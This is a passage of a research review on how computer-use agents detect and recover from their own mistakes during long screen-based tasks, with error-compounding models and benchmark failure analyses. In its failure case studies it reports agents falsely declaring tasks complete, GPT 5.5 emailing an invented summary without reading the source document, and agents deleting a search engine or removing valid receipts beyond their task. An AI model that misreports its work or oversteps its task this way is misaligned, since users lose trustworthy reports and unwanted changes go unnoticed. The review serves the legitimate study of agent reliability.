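# How computer-use agents notice and recover from their own mistakes in long graphical-interface tasks

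## How an agent works a screen and what counts as recovery

A computer-use agent is an AI model that completes tasks in ordinary software by looking at the screen and sending clicks and keystrokes, much as a person would. People use these agents to fill in web forms, book travel, edit documents and copy figures from one program to another. Their appeal is that nobody has to adapt the software. Other AI agents write code or call the interfaces that programs offer to one another (APIs), but many desktop applications, older company systems and websites have functions available only on screen. Some computer-use agents work from screenshots alone, while others also receive the underlying structure of a web page or can type commands into a terminal.

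Anthropic released its first computer-use model in public beta in October 2024, and OpenAI followed in January 2025. The tasks have since become longer. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *CUA-Recovery* that a typical task takes an agent about 30 actions on OSWorld, a widely used set of desktop tasks, and more than 300 on its 2026 successor, OSWorld 2.0. A task that long leaves a lot of room for error, and whether the agent finishes after a mistake depends on whether it notices what went wrong, corrects it and carries on.

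### The loop

The model acts on the computer only through a program that developers call a harness, which passes on the user's request, carries out each action the model selects and sends back the result. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the company's current guide for developers, uses the example of a request to save a picture of a cat to the desktop. The harness sends the request with a list of 17 operations, including clicking, typing, scrolling, dragging, waiting and taking a screenshot. Claude replies with an operation and its details, such as a left click 512 pixels across and 742 down. The harness clicks there, sends back the result and calls the model again. This repeats until the model replies without selecting an action, which the harness treats as the end of the task, or until the harness reaches a limit on the number of rounds. One round of looking, choosing and acting is a step,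 and the full sequence of steps in one attempt is a run.

Between the screenshot and the action comes reasoning. The model writes out a chain of thought that takes in the current screen along with earlier screens and actions, according to OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025), and only then picks its next move. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, put the whole arrangement into two lines. Let $g$ be the user's goal, $o_0$ the opening screen, $r_i$ the reasoning at step $i$, $a_i$ the action, and $o_i$ whatever comes back afterwards. The record of the run after step $t$ is

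$$\tau_{\le t} = (o_0, (r_i, a_i, o_i)_{i=1}^{t}),$$

and the agent draws its next action from its policy $\pi$, meaning its learned tendency to choose one action over another:

$$a_{t+1} \sim \pi(\cdot \mid g, \tau_{\le t}).$$

Apart from what it learned in training, the model can get information about an earlier mistake only through $\tau$. Several features of the loop make $\tau$ carry less of this information than it appears to.

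In Anthropic's guide, the harness returns a short text such as "OK" after a click and reports an error only when the action could not run, for instance because the coordinates lay outside the display. It therefore also reports a click on the wrong button as successful, and the model can detect the mistake only by looking at the screen.

The model also doesn't always check the screen after each action. It may put a click, some typing and a screenshot in a single reply, which saves time. The harness runs these in order and stops if one fails to execute. But a misplaced click still executes, so the harness types into whatever the click selected, and the model sees the result only after the batch ends.

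Hu and colleagues treat the computer as a state $s_i$ that includes files and application databases as well as the visible interface. An action changes the state, $s_i = \mathcal{T}(s_{i-1}, a_i)$, but the screenshot before each action, $o_i = \Omega(s_{i-1})$, shows only part of it. A wrong number in a saved file can therefore go unnoticed until a later step opens the file. Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model*, the launch post of October 2024, compares the model's view to a flipbook, because the model pieces together still pictures and can miss a notification that appears and disappears between them.

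### What stays in the history

Anthropic estimates that a screenshot takes roughly 1,000 to 1,800 tokens, the units in which models read text and images. Keeping all the screenshots from a run with 300 of them would take 300,000 to 540,000 tokens, so most harnesses drop the older ones.

Agents vary a lot in how much of their history they keep. Hu and colleagues kept the 20 most recent screenshots in their tests. *Qwen-CUA* (2026), a report from Alibaba's Qwen team and Xlang Lab on their own agent, describes the same limit. When a 21st screenshot arrives, the harness replaces the oldest ten with a fixed line of text, so from then on the model sees between 11 and 20. Its earlier reasoning and actions stay in full. The agent in *AutoGUIWorld* (2026) keeps only the last five steps with screenshots, the five before those as one-sentence descriptions, and the task instruction. Anthropic's guide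 suggests, as a default, cutting back to the last three screenshots every 25 turns, though for its newest models Anthropic prefers to have its own servers clear them.

Dropping old screenshots while keeping text can make recovery harder, because only the agent's own account of each old step remains. If the agent misread a screen at step 12, the misreading is still in its written reasoning at step 40, but the screenshot that would have contradicted it is gone.

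The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes a harness that keeps a limited number of recent frames and marks the older ones to show where each click landed or which path a drag took. When the text grows too long, the harness replaces it with a summary. The instructions for that summary separate commands the agent issued from effects it observed, because a saved file is stronger evidence of a finished export than an export command is. The agent can also write notes to itself, including corrections and precautions, which are kept when the text is summarised.

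### Mistakes, failures and root causes

Duan and colleagues borrow their terms from dependable-systems engineering, where an error is an incorrect state that may lead to a failure, and a failure is a departure from what the system was supposed to deliver. For agents, they extend "error" to cover misread instructions, wrong actions, unsupported assumptions and repetition that makes no progress. In plainer words, a mistake is something the agent gets wrong along the way, and a failure is a run that ends with the task undone, so a run can contain several mistakes and still succeed. Hu and colleagues apply a strict standard for success, scoring each run against a checklist and counting it as failed if any item is unsatisfied.

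Hu and colleagues trace a failure to its root-cause step, which they define as the earliest action that the agent did not undo and without which the task could still have been completed. In one of their cases, the task was to order one trophy for each award category listed in a document. The document listed ten categories, but the agent, an open-source model called EvoCUA-32B, counted nine, set the quantity to nine and placed the order. Submitting the order did the damage, but the root cause was the earlier miscount and the quantity that followed from it. If the agent had corrected the quantity to ten before ordering, the miscount would still have been a mistake but not a root cause. A step can therefore be labeled a root cause only after the run has failed.

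The error delay is the number of steps between the root cause and the first sign of trouble. Definitions of the endpoint differ slightly. Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, count up to the step where the error becomes identifiable, while Hu and colleagues count up to the step where it becomes explicit in the record of the run. An attentive annotator may spot a problem before it is explicit on screen, so the second count could well be longer for the same run.

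### Recovery, step by step

Duan and colleagues describe a short recovery from a real run in which an agent was looking up a flight on Delta's website.

- At step 3 the agent selects the browser's address bar instead of the departure field.
- At step 4 it types "SEA", the code for Seattle's airport, into the address bar.
- At step 5 it recognises the problem.
- At step 8 it reopens Delta's site and resumes the search.

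Recovery here has four parts. First, the mistake has to become visible, which happened no later than when the letters appeared in the wrong box. Second, the agent has to notice it, which took until step 5. Third, the agent has to repair the state of the computer, which took three more steps, apparently because the mistake had made it lose the page. Fourth, the task has to continue. This case was about as easy as recovery gets, because the evidence appeared almost at once and the mistake left nothing behind in a file, an account or somebody's inbox. The case of the nine trophies was harder in every respect.

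Any of the four parts can fail while the others work, and studies measure them differently. Duan and colleagues count an agent as having noticed an error if it explicitly acknowledges the error or plainly tries to fix it. Hu and colleagues restore a computer to its state after a mistake, hand it to an agent without warning, and have a second model read what the agent writes from then on. Their stricter test counts only a statement that something went wrong in the earlier work, not general caution.

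An agent can also recover from an error without any observable sign that it noticed. Duan and colleagues describe an agent that has already found the one product meeting all the requirements, yet keeps switching between two product pages and learning nothing new. It eventually picks the right product, which ends the loop and resolves the error, but it never diagnoses the problem. The researchers therefore label recognition and recovery separately.

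Studies define "recovered" differently. Duan and colleagues write a criterion for each error and mark it as recovered at the first step where the observed state meets that criterion, whether the agent rolled the mistake back or found a valid way around it. By this definition, the flight search counts as recovered at step 8 even if the agent later books the wrong date. Bu and colleagues, like Hu and colleagues, also require the agent to complete the entire task. The same agent will tend to have a higher recovery rate under the first definition than under the second, so comparing the two rates directly would be misleading.

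### Own mistakes, software faults and dead ends

An agent can also run into problems it didn't cause. Bu and colleagues call mistakes that come from the agent's own behaviour "policy-induced errors", such as clicking the wrong spot, misinterpreting the screen or pursuing the wrong subgoal. They distinguish these from disturbances in the environment, errors that experimenters plant, and attacks by hostile content, which other test sets cover.

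A software fault is a page that fails to load, a dialog that covers the work, or a display that locks. The agent's last action may have been right, and the sensible response is often to wait, dismiss the dialog or try again. A dead end is a route that cannot reach the goal, or a task that nobody could complete as asked. An agent that opens a settings menu and finds the setting isn't there has explored reasonably, but it needs to go back and try elsewhere, or report that the task can't be done. Hu and colleagues told several of their agents to declare failure only if the task was impossible, for example because the required data did not exist, and never just because it was hard.

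The agent has to tell these situations apart, and it can get this badly wrong. In another of Hu and colleagues' cases, EvoCUA-32B tried to type a command into a terminal, but the command never arrived and the terminal was idle at an empty prompt. The agent assumed the command was still running and waited 96 times in a row, until it had used up its allowance of actions. It had mistaken its own error for slow software, for which waiting would have been the right response.

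### What the laboratories said at launch

Both companies mentioned self-correction when they introduced their first products. Anthropic wrote in its launch post that the model "would even self-correct and retry tasks when it encountered obstacles", and presented this as a surprise because the model had been trained on only a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* also lists the ability to correct their own mistakes among the upgraded models' improvements. In the launch post, Anthropic also called the model slow and often error-prone, and described how Claude accidentally stopped a long screen recording while staff were recording a demonstration, losing all the footage.

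OpenAI said in *Introducing Operator* (2025) that Operator, an agent with its own web browser, could use its reasoning to correct its mistakes and would hand control back to the user when stuck. OpenAI also trained the underlying model to ask for confirmation before steps with outside effects, such as submitting an order or sending an email, so that a person could check the work before it became permanent. The model succeeded in 4 out of 10 attempts on an unfamiliar online text editor, with what OpenAI described as a lot of trial and error.

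Neither launch announcement said how often the model noticed or repaired a mistake. They reported success on whole tasks. Anthropic's model scored 14.9% on OSWorld and OpenAI's scored 38.1%, compared with a little over 70% for people. Later agents have far surpassed both models' scores. OpenAI also reported that its model did better when allowed more steps. The model may have used the extra steps to repair mistakes, or some tasks may simply have been long.

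In its current guide, Anthropic still warns developers that Claude sometimes acts as if its actions had succeeded without checking. It suggests prompting Claude to take a screenshot after every step, state in one sentence what the screenshot shows and whether the step worked, and move on only once it has worked.

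## Why small error rates matter over hundreds of steps

Taking a screenshot after every step slows an agent down, and on a short task the agent may do well enough without it. Skipping screenshots is riskier on a long task, because the chance of getting every step right is the chances for each step multiplied together, which shrinks as the task gets longer.

The best-known version of this argument is about text rather than clicks. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made it on a slide in his 2024 Harvard lecture, *Objective-Driven AI*. Language models write one token at a time. If each token has probability $e$ of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, an answer of $n$ tokens is correct with probability $(1-e)^n$, which falls exponentially towards zero as $n$ grows. LeCun called such models "doomed" and wrote, "It's not fixable (without a major redesign)." He repeated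 the claim at a New York University seminar in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls Auto-Regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

The algebra is correct, so the dispute is about its assumptions. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists three: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and errors are never corrected. With one error per hundred tokens, these assumptions imply that the chance of a flawless answer halves about every 70 tokens. Models routinely write correct programs many times longer than that, so either their real error rate is far smaller or they repair some of their errors. In a 2024 interview, Lex Fridman asked LeCun whether a model might correct itself as it goes. LeCun granted in the same interview that independence is a strong assumption, as Sawtell-Rickson recounts in *Autoregressive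 Errors are Independent?* (2025).

For a computer-use agent, $n$ counts actions instead of tokens. Unlike a model writing text on its own, the agent sees a new screen after it acts, which gives it outside evidence to check itself against. The assumption that errors are final is therefore weaker here than it is for text.

### The arithmetic

Let $p$ be the chance of a mistake at each step, $q$ the chance that the agent repairs a given mistake, and $n$ the number of steps. Without repair, the agent succeeds only if it makes no mistakes at all. With repair, a step does lasting damage only if the agent errs and then fails to fix the error, which happens with probability $p(1-q)$. The two success rates are

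$$(1-p)^n \quad\text{and}\quad (1-p(1-q))^n.$$

An agent that gets 98% of its steps right has a per-step error rate of $p = 0.02$. The table uses task lengths of 30 steps, as on OSWorld, and 318 steps, the average for Claude Opus 4.7 on *OSWorld 2.0* (2026).

| Steps | No repair ($q=0$) | Half repaired ($q=0.5$) | Nine in ten repaired ($q=0.9$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 54.5% | 74% | 94% |
| 318 | 0.2% | 4% | 53% |

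Over 318 steps this agent makes about six mistakes on average. Repairing half of them still leaves three, and one is enough to fail.

In this model, the success rate depends on $p$ and $q$ only through the product $p(1-q)$. Starting from $p = 0.02$ with no repair, halving $p$ has the same effect as raising $q$ to 0.5, since both give a product of 0.01. It is therefore impossible to tell from a success rate alone whether an agent makes fewer mistakes or fixes more of them. The same increase in $q$ also raises success more when $q$ is already high. At $p = 0.02$, going from $q = 0.9$ to $q = 0.95$ halves the rate of unrepaired mistakes and lifts success at 318 steps from 53% to 73%. To reach 90%, the agent would have to repair about 98% of its mistakes.

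Opus 4.7, taking one action at a time, completed 13.9% of the tasks in *OSWorld 2.0*. In the model, that corresponds to a $p(1-q)$ of about 0.6%, or one unrepaired mistake every 160 steps. On the original OSWorld, leading agents complete 79% to 83% of tasks, which corresponds to a rate of 0.6% to 0.8% at 30 steps per task. Roughly the same rate of unrepaired mistakes therefore accounts for both scores, and only the task length differs.

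I'd be wary of that agreement, because what counts as a step varies. Claude Opus 4.8 took about 190 actions per task when it sent them one at a time and about 480 when it could send several together, yet it completed 18.5% of tasks in the first case and 20.6% in the second. If every action carried a fixed risk, the second completion rate should have been far lower. The risk probably depends more on the decisions a task requires than on the number of clicks. It also depends on the harness. *StateAct* (2026) describes an agent that uses the same model but works mostly from files and program data rather than screenshots, with a separate check on the saved result. That agent completed 26.9% of tasks.

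### Where the assumptions give way

Mistakes are not independent. Opus 4.8's best configuration earned an average partial score of 54.8% in *OSWorld 2.0*, where a task has about 27 checkpoints. If the agent had that chance of passing each checkpoint independently, it would pass all 27 about once in ten million attempts. It passed every checkpoint on a fifth of tasks. Failures evidently bunch together, partly because some tasks are much harder than others and partly because one mistake leads to the next. For a given average number of mistakes, bunching leaves more runs with none.

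Repair takes extra steps, and the agent can err during those too. If every mistake adds five steps, a 318-step task takes about 353, and with $q = 0.9$ success drops only modestly, from 53% to 49%. The drop is larger if the harness cuts the run off. On *Odysseys* (2026), a set of long web tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 44.5% perfectly within 100 steps and 76.5% within 200, and its efficiency score hardly changed. Many of the failures at 100 steps were therefore unfinished runs, though the result doesn't separate extra steps spent on repair from extra steps spent on ordinary work. A higher step limit does not help every agent. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stayed near 14% on *OSWorld 2.0* whether the limit was 150, 300 or 500 steps. Annotators found that it had stopped too early or wrongly declared the task done in 83% of its runs.

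The formula with $q$ also allows only one chance to repair each mistake. Miranda suggests a different model, in which the system is either on track or off it and, when off, has a chance $r$ of returning at every step. Over a long run, the probability of being on track settles at $r/(p+r)$ instead of falling to zero. With $p = 0.02$ and $r = 0.1$, it levels off at 83%, provided that mistakes stay repairable.

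Some mistakes on a computer can't be undone. An agent cannot recall a sent email or, in many cases, restore an overwritten file. If one mistake in ten is beyond repair and the agent fixes 90% of the rest, its success rate at 318 steps is 30%, compared with 53% if it fixes 90% of all mistakes.

*OS-Marathon* (Wu, Ai and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 100 repetitive tasks, such as entering a stack of receipts into an expense form or grading a class's exam papers, which take people roughly 50 to 200 steps. GPT-5.4 got 68% of individual fields right and 51% of subtasks (one receipt entered correctly in full, for example), but only 11.5% of whole tasks. People completed about 83% of whole tasks.

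GPT-5.4 completed 67% of subtasks in web forms, 29% in spreadsheets and 24% in documents, while people scored between 76% and 83% on all three. Wu and colleagues attribute the gap to how easily mistakes can be undone, since a web form limits what a user can do and usually allows corrections, while a stray drag or a misplaced paste can ruin a spreadsheet. That is plausible, but the spreadsheet and document tasks also included the grading and insurance work, which requires more cross-checking between sources, so the comparison can't separate the two causes.

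In the same tasks, unnoticed mistakes also damage later work. An entry in the wrong field displaces the next one, and a wrong amount makes the summary wrong even if the agent adds correctly. Wu and colleagues tried to contain this damage by giving each subtask to a fresh agent, but subtask success fell from 25% to 16% for an agent built on GPT-5. In one run, the fifth agent mistook uploaded receipts for incorrect ones and removed them, then searched the wrong folder for them and gave up. The sixth agent had no information about this. It found the numbers filled in, interpreted its instruction as only to upload a receipt, did so and reported success.

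That chain began when the agent repaired something that wasn't broken, which neither formula accounts for. An agent that looks harder for mistakes may raise both $q$ and $p$.

A recording of a person doing a few of the subtasks did help. The same agent looked up the relevant part of the recording at each step, and its subtask success rose from 25% to 41%. Wu and colleagues note that the recording cannot help the agent recover once it has deviated, so the gain presumably came from a lower $p$.

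### How success falls with length

Data on tasks of different lengths offer a more direct test. In May 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord, in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, reanalysed results from METR, a research organisation that had timed people on 170 software, cybersecurity and reasoning tasks and then given the tasks to AI agents. He found that a constant chance of failure per minute of human working time fitted the agents' results about as well as METR's own curve. Under this model each agent has a half-life, $T_{50}$, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and its success rate on a task of length $t$ is

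$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}}.$$

If an agent's error rate is constant, doubling a task's length squares the success rate. An agent that needs to succeed 80% of the time can take on tasks only about a third as long as $T_{50}$, the length at which it succeeds half the time. For 99%, the tasks can be only about a seventieth as long. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a $T_{50}$ of 59 minutes and succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of 15 minutes, a quarter of $T_{50}$ instead of a third. Ord considered this difference within the noise.

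Ord reasoned that if tasks are chains of subtasks and failing any one of them fails the whole, then agents must be poor at recovering from earlier mistakes. People's success rate fell more slowly. They succeeded about half the time at 1.5 hours, and a constant failure rate would have left them at about 6% by 12 hours, but they were still above 20%. He suggested that people may be better at correcting failed subtasks, or that the average mixed people of different ability.

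In February 2026 Ord withdrew the constant rate. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted another researcher's reanalysis, which added one parameter, $k$, to the curve:

$$S(t) = 2^{-(t/T_{50})^k}.$$

When $k = 1$, this is the half-life model, which has a constant failure rate. When $k$ is below 1, the failure rate falls as tasks get longer. The value of $k$ was around 0.6 for every agent and 0.37 for people. At ten times $T_{50}$, the success rate is 0.1% with $k = 1$, 6% with $k = 0.6$ and 20% with $k = 0.37$. Newer models had much longer half-lives, but their $k$ hardly changed.

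METR's data can't establish that $k$ measures recovery, or that people recover better than agents and agents aren't improving. The data record whether a run succeeded but not when it went wrong, so the falling failure rate comes from comparing different tasks. A mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same pattern even if the agents never corrected a mistake. Ord also notes that METR's original curve fits slightly better than the new one, and that the two differ by a factor of 20 in the task length at which an agent reaches 99% success.

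In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) kept the kind of task fixed and made it longer, either by inserting steps that no agent could skip or by joining several tasks together. They tested GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet on web, operating-system, database and simulated-robot tasks. As tasks grew longer, success rates held steady or fell slightly at first and then dropped sharply, with web tasks among the earliest to drop. A constant failure rate per step would make success fall fastest at the start, and a falling failure rate would concentrate the losses there even more. Perhaps adding dependent parts to a task makes failure at each step more likely as the task grows, while comparisons of separate tasks mostly reflect differences in difficulty. Both models are well behind the current frontier, so the lengths at which their success dropped are out of date.

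Wu and colleagues split their tasks by length. GPT-5.4 completed 16.2% of the tasks that people finish within 100 steps and 6.8% of those that take people 100 to 200 steps. If tasks in the second group are about twice as long, a constant error rate per step would have cut success further, to 2.6%. Success on individual subtasks fell only from 55% to 48%.

In *OSWorld 2.0*, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of tasks that take a person under 45 minutes, and no model completed any that take more than 163 minutes. The zero is unsurprising with so few tasks of that length, because a constant failure rate per minute that gives 22% success at 45 minutes gives 0.4% at 163. Human time was a poor guide to difficulty for short tasks. Only 11% of the tasks that people finish within half an hour were easy for agents and 44% were hard, because some required actions trivial for a person, such as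 closing a pop-up that moves around the screen.

These results don't all follow the same curve. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long-running agents, lists as an open question whether any general theory can predict reliability on long tasks.

### A proposed law of recovery

Vuddanti and Chittiprolu (2026), in *Recoverability Has a Law*, first released in January, propose such a theory for a narrower case: agents that call software tools directly and have to cope when a call fails. They want to predict an agent's regret, meaning how much worse it does than the best possible recovery method would. Each step that ends in an unresolved failure adds to the loss, as does the cost of the step, and later steps count for less. Since nobody can observe the best possible method, they estimate regret from an efficiency score,

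$$\text{ES} = \frac{\text{RR}}{1+\lambda C}, \qquad \text{regret} \approx \frac{1-\text{ES}}{1-\gamma},$$

where RR is the share of runs that succeed, $C$ is the cost on a scale from 0 to 1, $\lambda = 0.5$ sets how much cost matters, and $\gamma = 0.9$ is the discount on later steps. Their best method succeeded in 94.7% of runs and had an efficiency score of 0.814, so the predicted regret is $0.186/0.1 = 1.86$. They measured 1.87. For an agent with no recovery method, they predicted 6.88 and measured 7.17. Across five methods the error stayed under 5%.

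The fit is less impressive than it looks because the efficiency score already includes the success rate, which determines much of the regret. Vuddanti and Chittiprolu also measure regret against the best method they tested, and they concede that this shared reference point may account for part of the agreement. By that definition the best method should have a regret of zero, but the lowest in their main results is 1.87, and I can't explain the discrepancy.

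Little of it applies to agents working on a screen. The faults in these tests were mostly problems such as malformed responses and changed data formats, which the agent did not cause and which are often easier to notice than a misplaced click. The law also assumes that recovery leaves no lasting changes, but computer-use agents work on files, orders and messages, where changes can last. The four models tested were small, with 8 to 32 billion parameters.

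Vuddanti and Chittiprolu tracked a recovery score, which deducts for corrective effort, over six successive recovery steps. Without a recovery method, the agent's score fell from 35 at the first step to zero at the sixth. With the best method, it peaked at 86 at the second step and fell to 60 by the sixth. If graphical-interface tasks follow a similar pattern, $q$ is not constant, and a mistake becomes harder to repair the longer it persists.

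## What mistakes agents make and how long they stay hidden

An agent can fix a mistake early only if there is some sign of it, and some mistakes leave the screen looking normal. To see which kinds of mistake occur on long tasks, Hu and colleagues collected 619 failed runs by six agents (GPT 5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Kimi-K3 and three smaller open models). The agents worked on an office manager's simulated computer with up to 17 applications. The researchers chained short tasks into long ones, so that an agent had to find a value in one part before it could use it in the next. They had already used a program to complete each chain correctly, so they knew the right value at every stage and could look for where a run departed from it. Ten graduate students then labelled each failure's root cause, error type and first visible sign.

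Their 12 types fall into four groups:

- **Perception (36.1%)** covers actions that achieve nothing (12.6%), misjudged progress (9.7%), misread states of a page or program (8.0%) and misread details (5.8%).
- **Termination (23.5%)** covers running out of steps (12.7%) and declaring the task done too early (10.8%).
- **Planning (21.2%)** covers invented data (9.1%), the wrong scope, such as the wrong year or set of records (8.1%), and misunderstood goals (3.9%).
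- **Execution (19.1%)** covers choosing the wrong control (7.3%), aiming at the right one and missing (6.0%) and entering the wrong text or value (5.8%).

Planning and perception together account for 57.3% of root causes, and Hu and colleagues conclude that most failures are wrong decisions rather than wrong clicks. The split depends on how they defined the categories. In their example of an action that achieves nothing, an agent reached the final review of an order and then clicked the same spot more than 60 times without placing it. That could just as well be an execution error. Counting all errors of this type as execution errors would raise execution to 31.7% and lower the combined share of planning and perception to 44.7%. Running out of steps, the largest single type, is hardly a root cause, since an agent runs out because of something it did earlier.

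The shares also reflect weak agents more than strong ones. Of the 2,250 test states that Hu and colleagues took from these runs, 83% came from the three smaller models. Even with three attempts, those models complete only 5% to 18% of the short tasks that make up the chains.

### Common mistakes and stubborn ones

Bu and colleagues started from about 1,500 failed runs by 12 agents on OSWorld, where tasks are much shorter. Experts located the root cause of each failure and assigned each run one or more of 11 error types. The counts below cover the runs in the researchers' test set. The last column gives the average share of tasks that five agents completed when they resumed after the mistake.

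| Error type | Labels | Completed after the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Not stopping when the task is done or impossible | 13 | 11.1% |
| Working on the wrong file, cell range or slide | 40 | 12.7% |
| Misunderstanding the goal | 23 | 16.7% |
| Choosing a wrong value or option | 36 | 22.8% |
| Lacking knowledge of the application | 31 | 22.9% |
| Using an unsuitable shortcut, command or function | 50 | 23.1% |
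| Skipping a necessary step | 67 | 28.6% |
| Aiming at the right target and missing | 105 | 35.2% |
| Taking an action with no effect | 68 | 42.6% |
| Choosing the wrong button or menu item | 64 | 43.1% |
| Typing the wrong text | 21 | 45.4% |

Missing the target was the most common error but one of the easier ones to repair. Mistakes about what to work on and when to stop were the hardest to repair, though the figure for not stopping is based on only 13 labels.

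One of those cases shows how an agent can do harm after completing its task. A user wanted Chrome to stop opening a particular website at startup. The agent chose the right setting at step 4, then went on to open the appearance and search-engine menus. When an agent called OpenCUA continued from there, it deleted Bing from the list of search engines.

### Why a wrong click shows and a wrong year doesn't

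An agent that clicks or types usually expects a particular change on the screen. If the click misses, the next screenshot contradicts that expectation. In one of Hu and colleagues' cases, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B opened the box for writing a post on a professional networking site and typed its draft, but the box wasn't active. The text went into Firefox's search bar and the box stayed empty, both in plain view. (The agent typed the draft again in the same way, so even a visible mistake doesn't guarantee a correction.)

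Opening the wrong record produces no such contradiction. In another task, EvoCUA-32B had to find the wage on the most recent prior-year tax return. It reached a page listing returns for 2024 and 2023 and opened the one for 2023. The next screen showed a filed return, as the agent expected. The same misjudgement had led to both the click and the expectation, so the screen appeared to confirm them. To catch the error, the agent had to compare the year on the screen with the instruction and the previous page.

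Sometimes the evidence of a mistake is in a different application from the one the agent is using. Asked to create five events in a shared web calendar, with invitees and reminders, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B opened the desktop's own calendar program instead. Every click landed where the agent aimed it and five events appeared, but the shared calendar stayed empty and nobody received an invitation. Hu and colleagues classify this as an execution error because the agent picked the wrong icon, although they also write that execution errors become visible in the next observation. This one was visible only to an agent that checked which calendar it had open, so an error's category is an imperfect guide to how long the mistake will stay hidden.

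GPT 5.5 was asked to read a project document, summarise it and email the summary to a colleague for approval. It never opened the document. It wrote an email with an invented work plan, collaborators and June 26 deadline, and sent it. Looking at the current screen could not have exposed the mistake, because the draft looked like a good summary.

Text output can mislead in the same way. In one of Bu and colleagues' runs, the agent had to save 30 seconds of processor statistics to a file on the desktop. It gave only a file name, perhaps assuming the terminal was already in the desktop folder, so the file went to the user's home folder. The command worked as typed, so it produced no error.

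These cases fit the repair rates in the table. Agents completed 43.1% of tasks after choosing a wrong button, but only 12.7% after working on the wrong file, cell range or slide.

### How many steps pass

In 602 of the 619 failures Hu and colleagues studied, the error became explicit before the recording ended. The median delay between the root cause and the first explicit evidence was 17 steps, and 78.1% of errors surfaced at least three steps after the root cause. In 361 of the 602 failures (60%), the first explicit evidence came at the final step.

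One of the longer delays occurred when a user asked Kimi-K3 for his usual order from Sweetgreen, a restaurant chain. At step 3 the agent failed to open the order history, which it needed to identify the usual order. It carried on, and the error became explicit only at step 43, when the agent wrongly reported that it had finished.

When the first sign of a mistake appears at the final step, it is of little use to the agent, which has stopped by then. Such cases also affect how to read the median, because their delay is the number of steps that were left in the run and would be longer in a longer run. Running out of steps and stopping too early, which make up about 145 of the 619 failures, tend to surface at the end almost by definition. Hu and colleagues also designed their tasks so that an early mistake would spread into later work. The 17-step median therefore applies to long, interdependent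 tasks and shouldn't be carried over to short ones. Bu and colleagues had annotators label the delay in 300 failed runs on OSWorld and found that errors may surface only after several steps, whereas mistakes in the data used to train agents mostly show at once.

By the time the evidence arrives, the harness may already have dropped the screenshot of the mistake.

Agents that work in a terminal can also make mistakes that stay hidden for many steps. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of command-line coding agents, describes a run in which the agent tried to enter a project folder at step 2. The command failed without printing anything, so the agent assumed it had worked. It built a website in the wrong folder until step 23, when a version-control command returned an error.

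Mistakes can also stay hidden because agents overlook evidence of them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), whose sample includes teams of agents that hand work to one another, found that 72% of failed runs contained evidence contradicting the error before the failure. In 88% of those runs, no agent acted on it, which works out to about 63% of all failed runs.

This is compatible with the long delays in Hu and colleagues' data, because the two studies count different things. The page listing both tax returns contradicted the choice of 2023 before the error became explicit, so part of the delay comes from agents not using information they already had. The same study found that people often pick a decisive step that comes after the wrong belief first entered a plan or a list of facts. If that also holds for computer-use agents, human annotators date some root causes too late, and the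 true delays are longer than measured.

Signs of failure may appear in an agent's reasoning well before a run ends. *CURA* (2026), which proposes an alarm for failing runs, searched the reasoning from 361 OSWorld runs for phrases that signal a change of course. Such phrases appeared in 59 of 71 failed runs (83%) but also in 131 of 290 successful ones (45%), so they are a noisy signal. Failed runs had an average of 25.6 of these phrases and successful runs 3.5, though failed runs were also 2.4 times as long. In one failed spreadsheet run, the agent wrote, "I need to undo this and try a different approach," and later declared the task done.

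### Scoring the steps in between

*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures an agent's progress step by step, rather than judging where a whole run went wrong, as root-cause labelling does. The Nvidia team split 305 desktop tasks into 2,814 subgoals, about nine per task, which the agent has to complete in order. For every step in a set of recorded runs, annotators marked which subgoal the agent was pursuing, whether that subgoal was possible, whether the step made progress and whether it completed the subgoal, producing 67,264 labels. GPT-5.6 Sol then applied the same scheme to new runs by 14 models.

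The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, completed every feasible subgoal in 77.7% of tasks. Its clicks made progress 92.5% of the time and its drags 74.3%. For its predecessor, Opus 4.7, the click and drag figures were 86.3% and 41.0%. Clicking is therefore a small part of what goes wrong for the strongest models, but dragging is still a weakness. Weaker models still struggle with basic pointing. Only 39.0% of Minimax M3's clicks made progress, and it often missed the button that closes a window. But a step without progress isn't always a mistake, because an agent may have to open a menu to learn that an option isn't there.

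Subgoal scores also give a rough idea of when failing runs go wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 completed nearly the same share of tasks, 74.8% and 75.7%, but Sol completed 93.1% of feasible subgoals and Opus 5 completed 85.6%. If subgoals are spread evenly over tasks, Sol missed about a quarter of the subgoals in the tasks it failed, while Opus 5 missed almost 60%. Since the subgoals must be done in order, Opus 5's failures probably began earlier in the task.

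Agents spend more steps on subgoals they fail than on those they complete. Claude Sonnet 5 took 9.9 steps per completed subgoal and 28.7 per failed one, while GPT-5.6 Sol took 4.9 and 8.2. Even successful runs can waste many steps. In one run, Opus 5 completed every subgoal but spent 59 consecutive steps on irrelevant actions, which a score based on the final result would not reflect.

The figures on subgoal completion are more reliable than those on individual steps. GPT-5.6 Sol matched the human labels for subgoal completion in 94.1% of cases, close to the 95.6% for independent human reviewers. On whether a single step made progress, it scored 74.7 out of 100 against the human labels, compared with 94.1 for the reviewers.

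### Failures that weren't the agent's

Studies of failed runs are reliable only if the runs really failed. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) checked this for 150 public runs that five test sets had marked as failures. Two AI models reviewed every run. Two groups of people then independently reviewed 104 of them, including every run on which the models disagreed.

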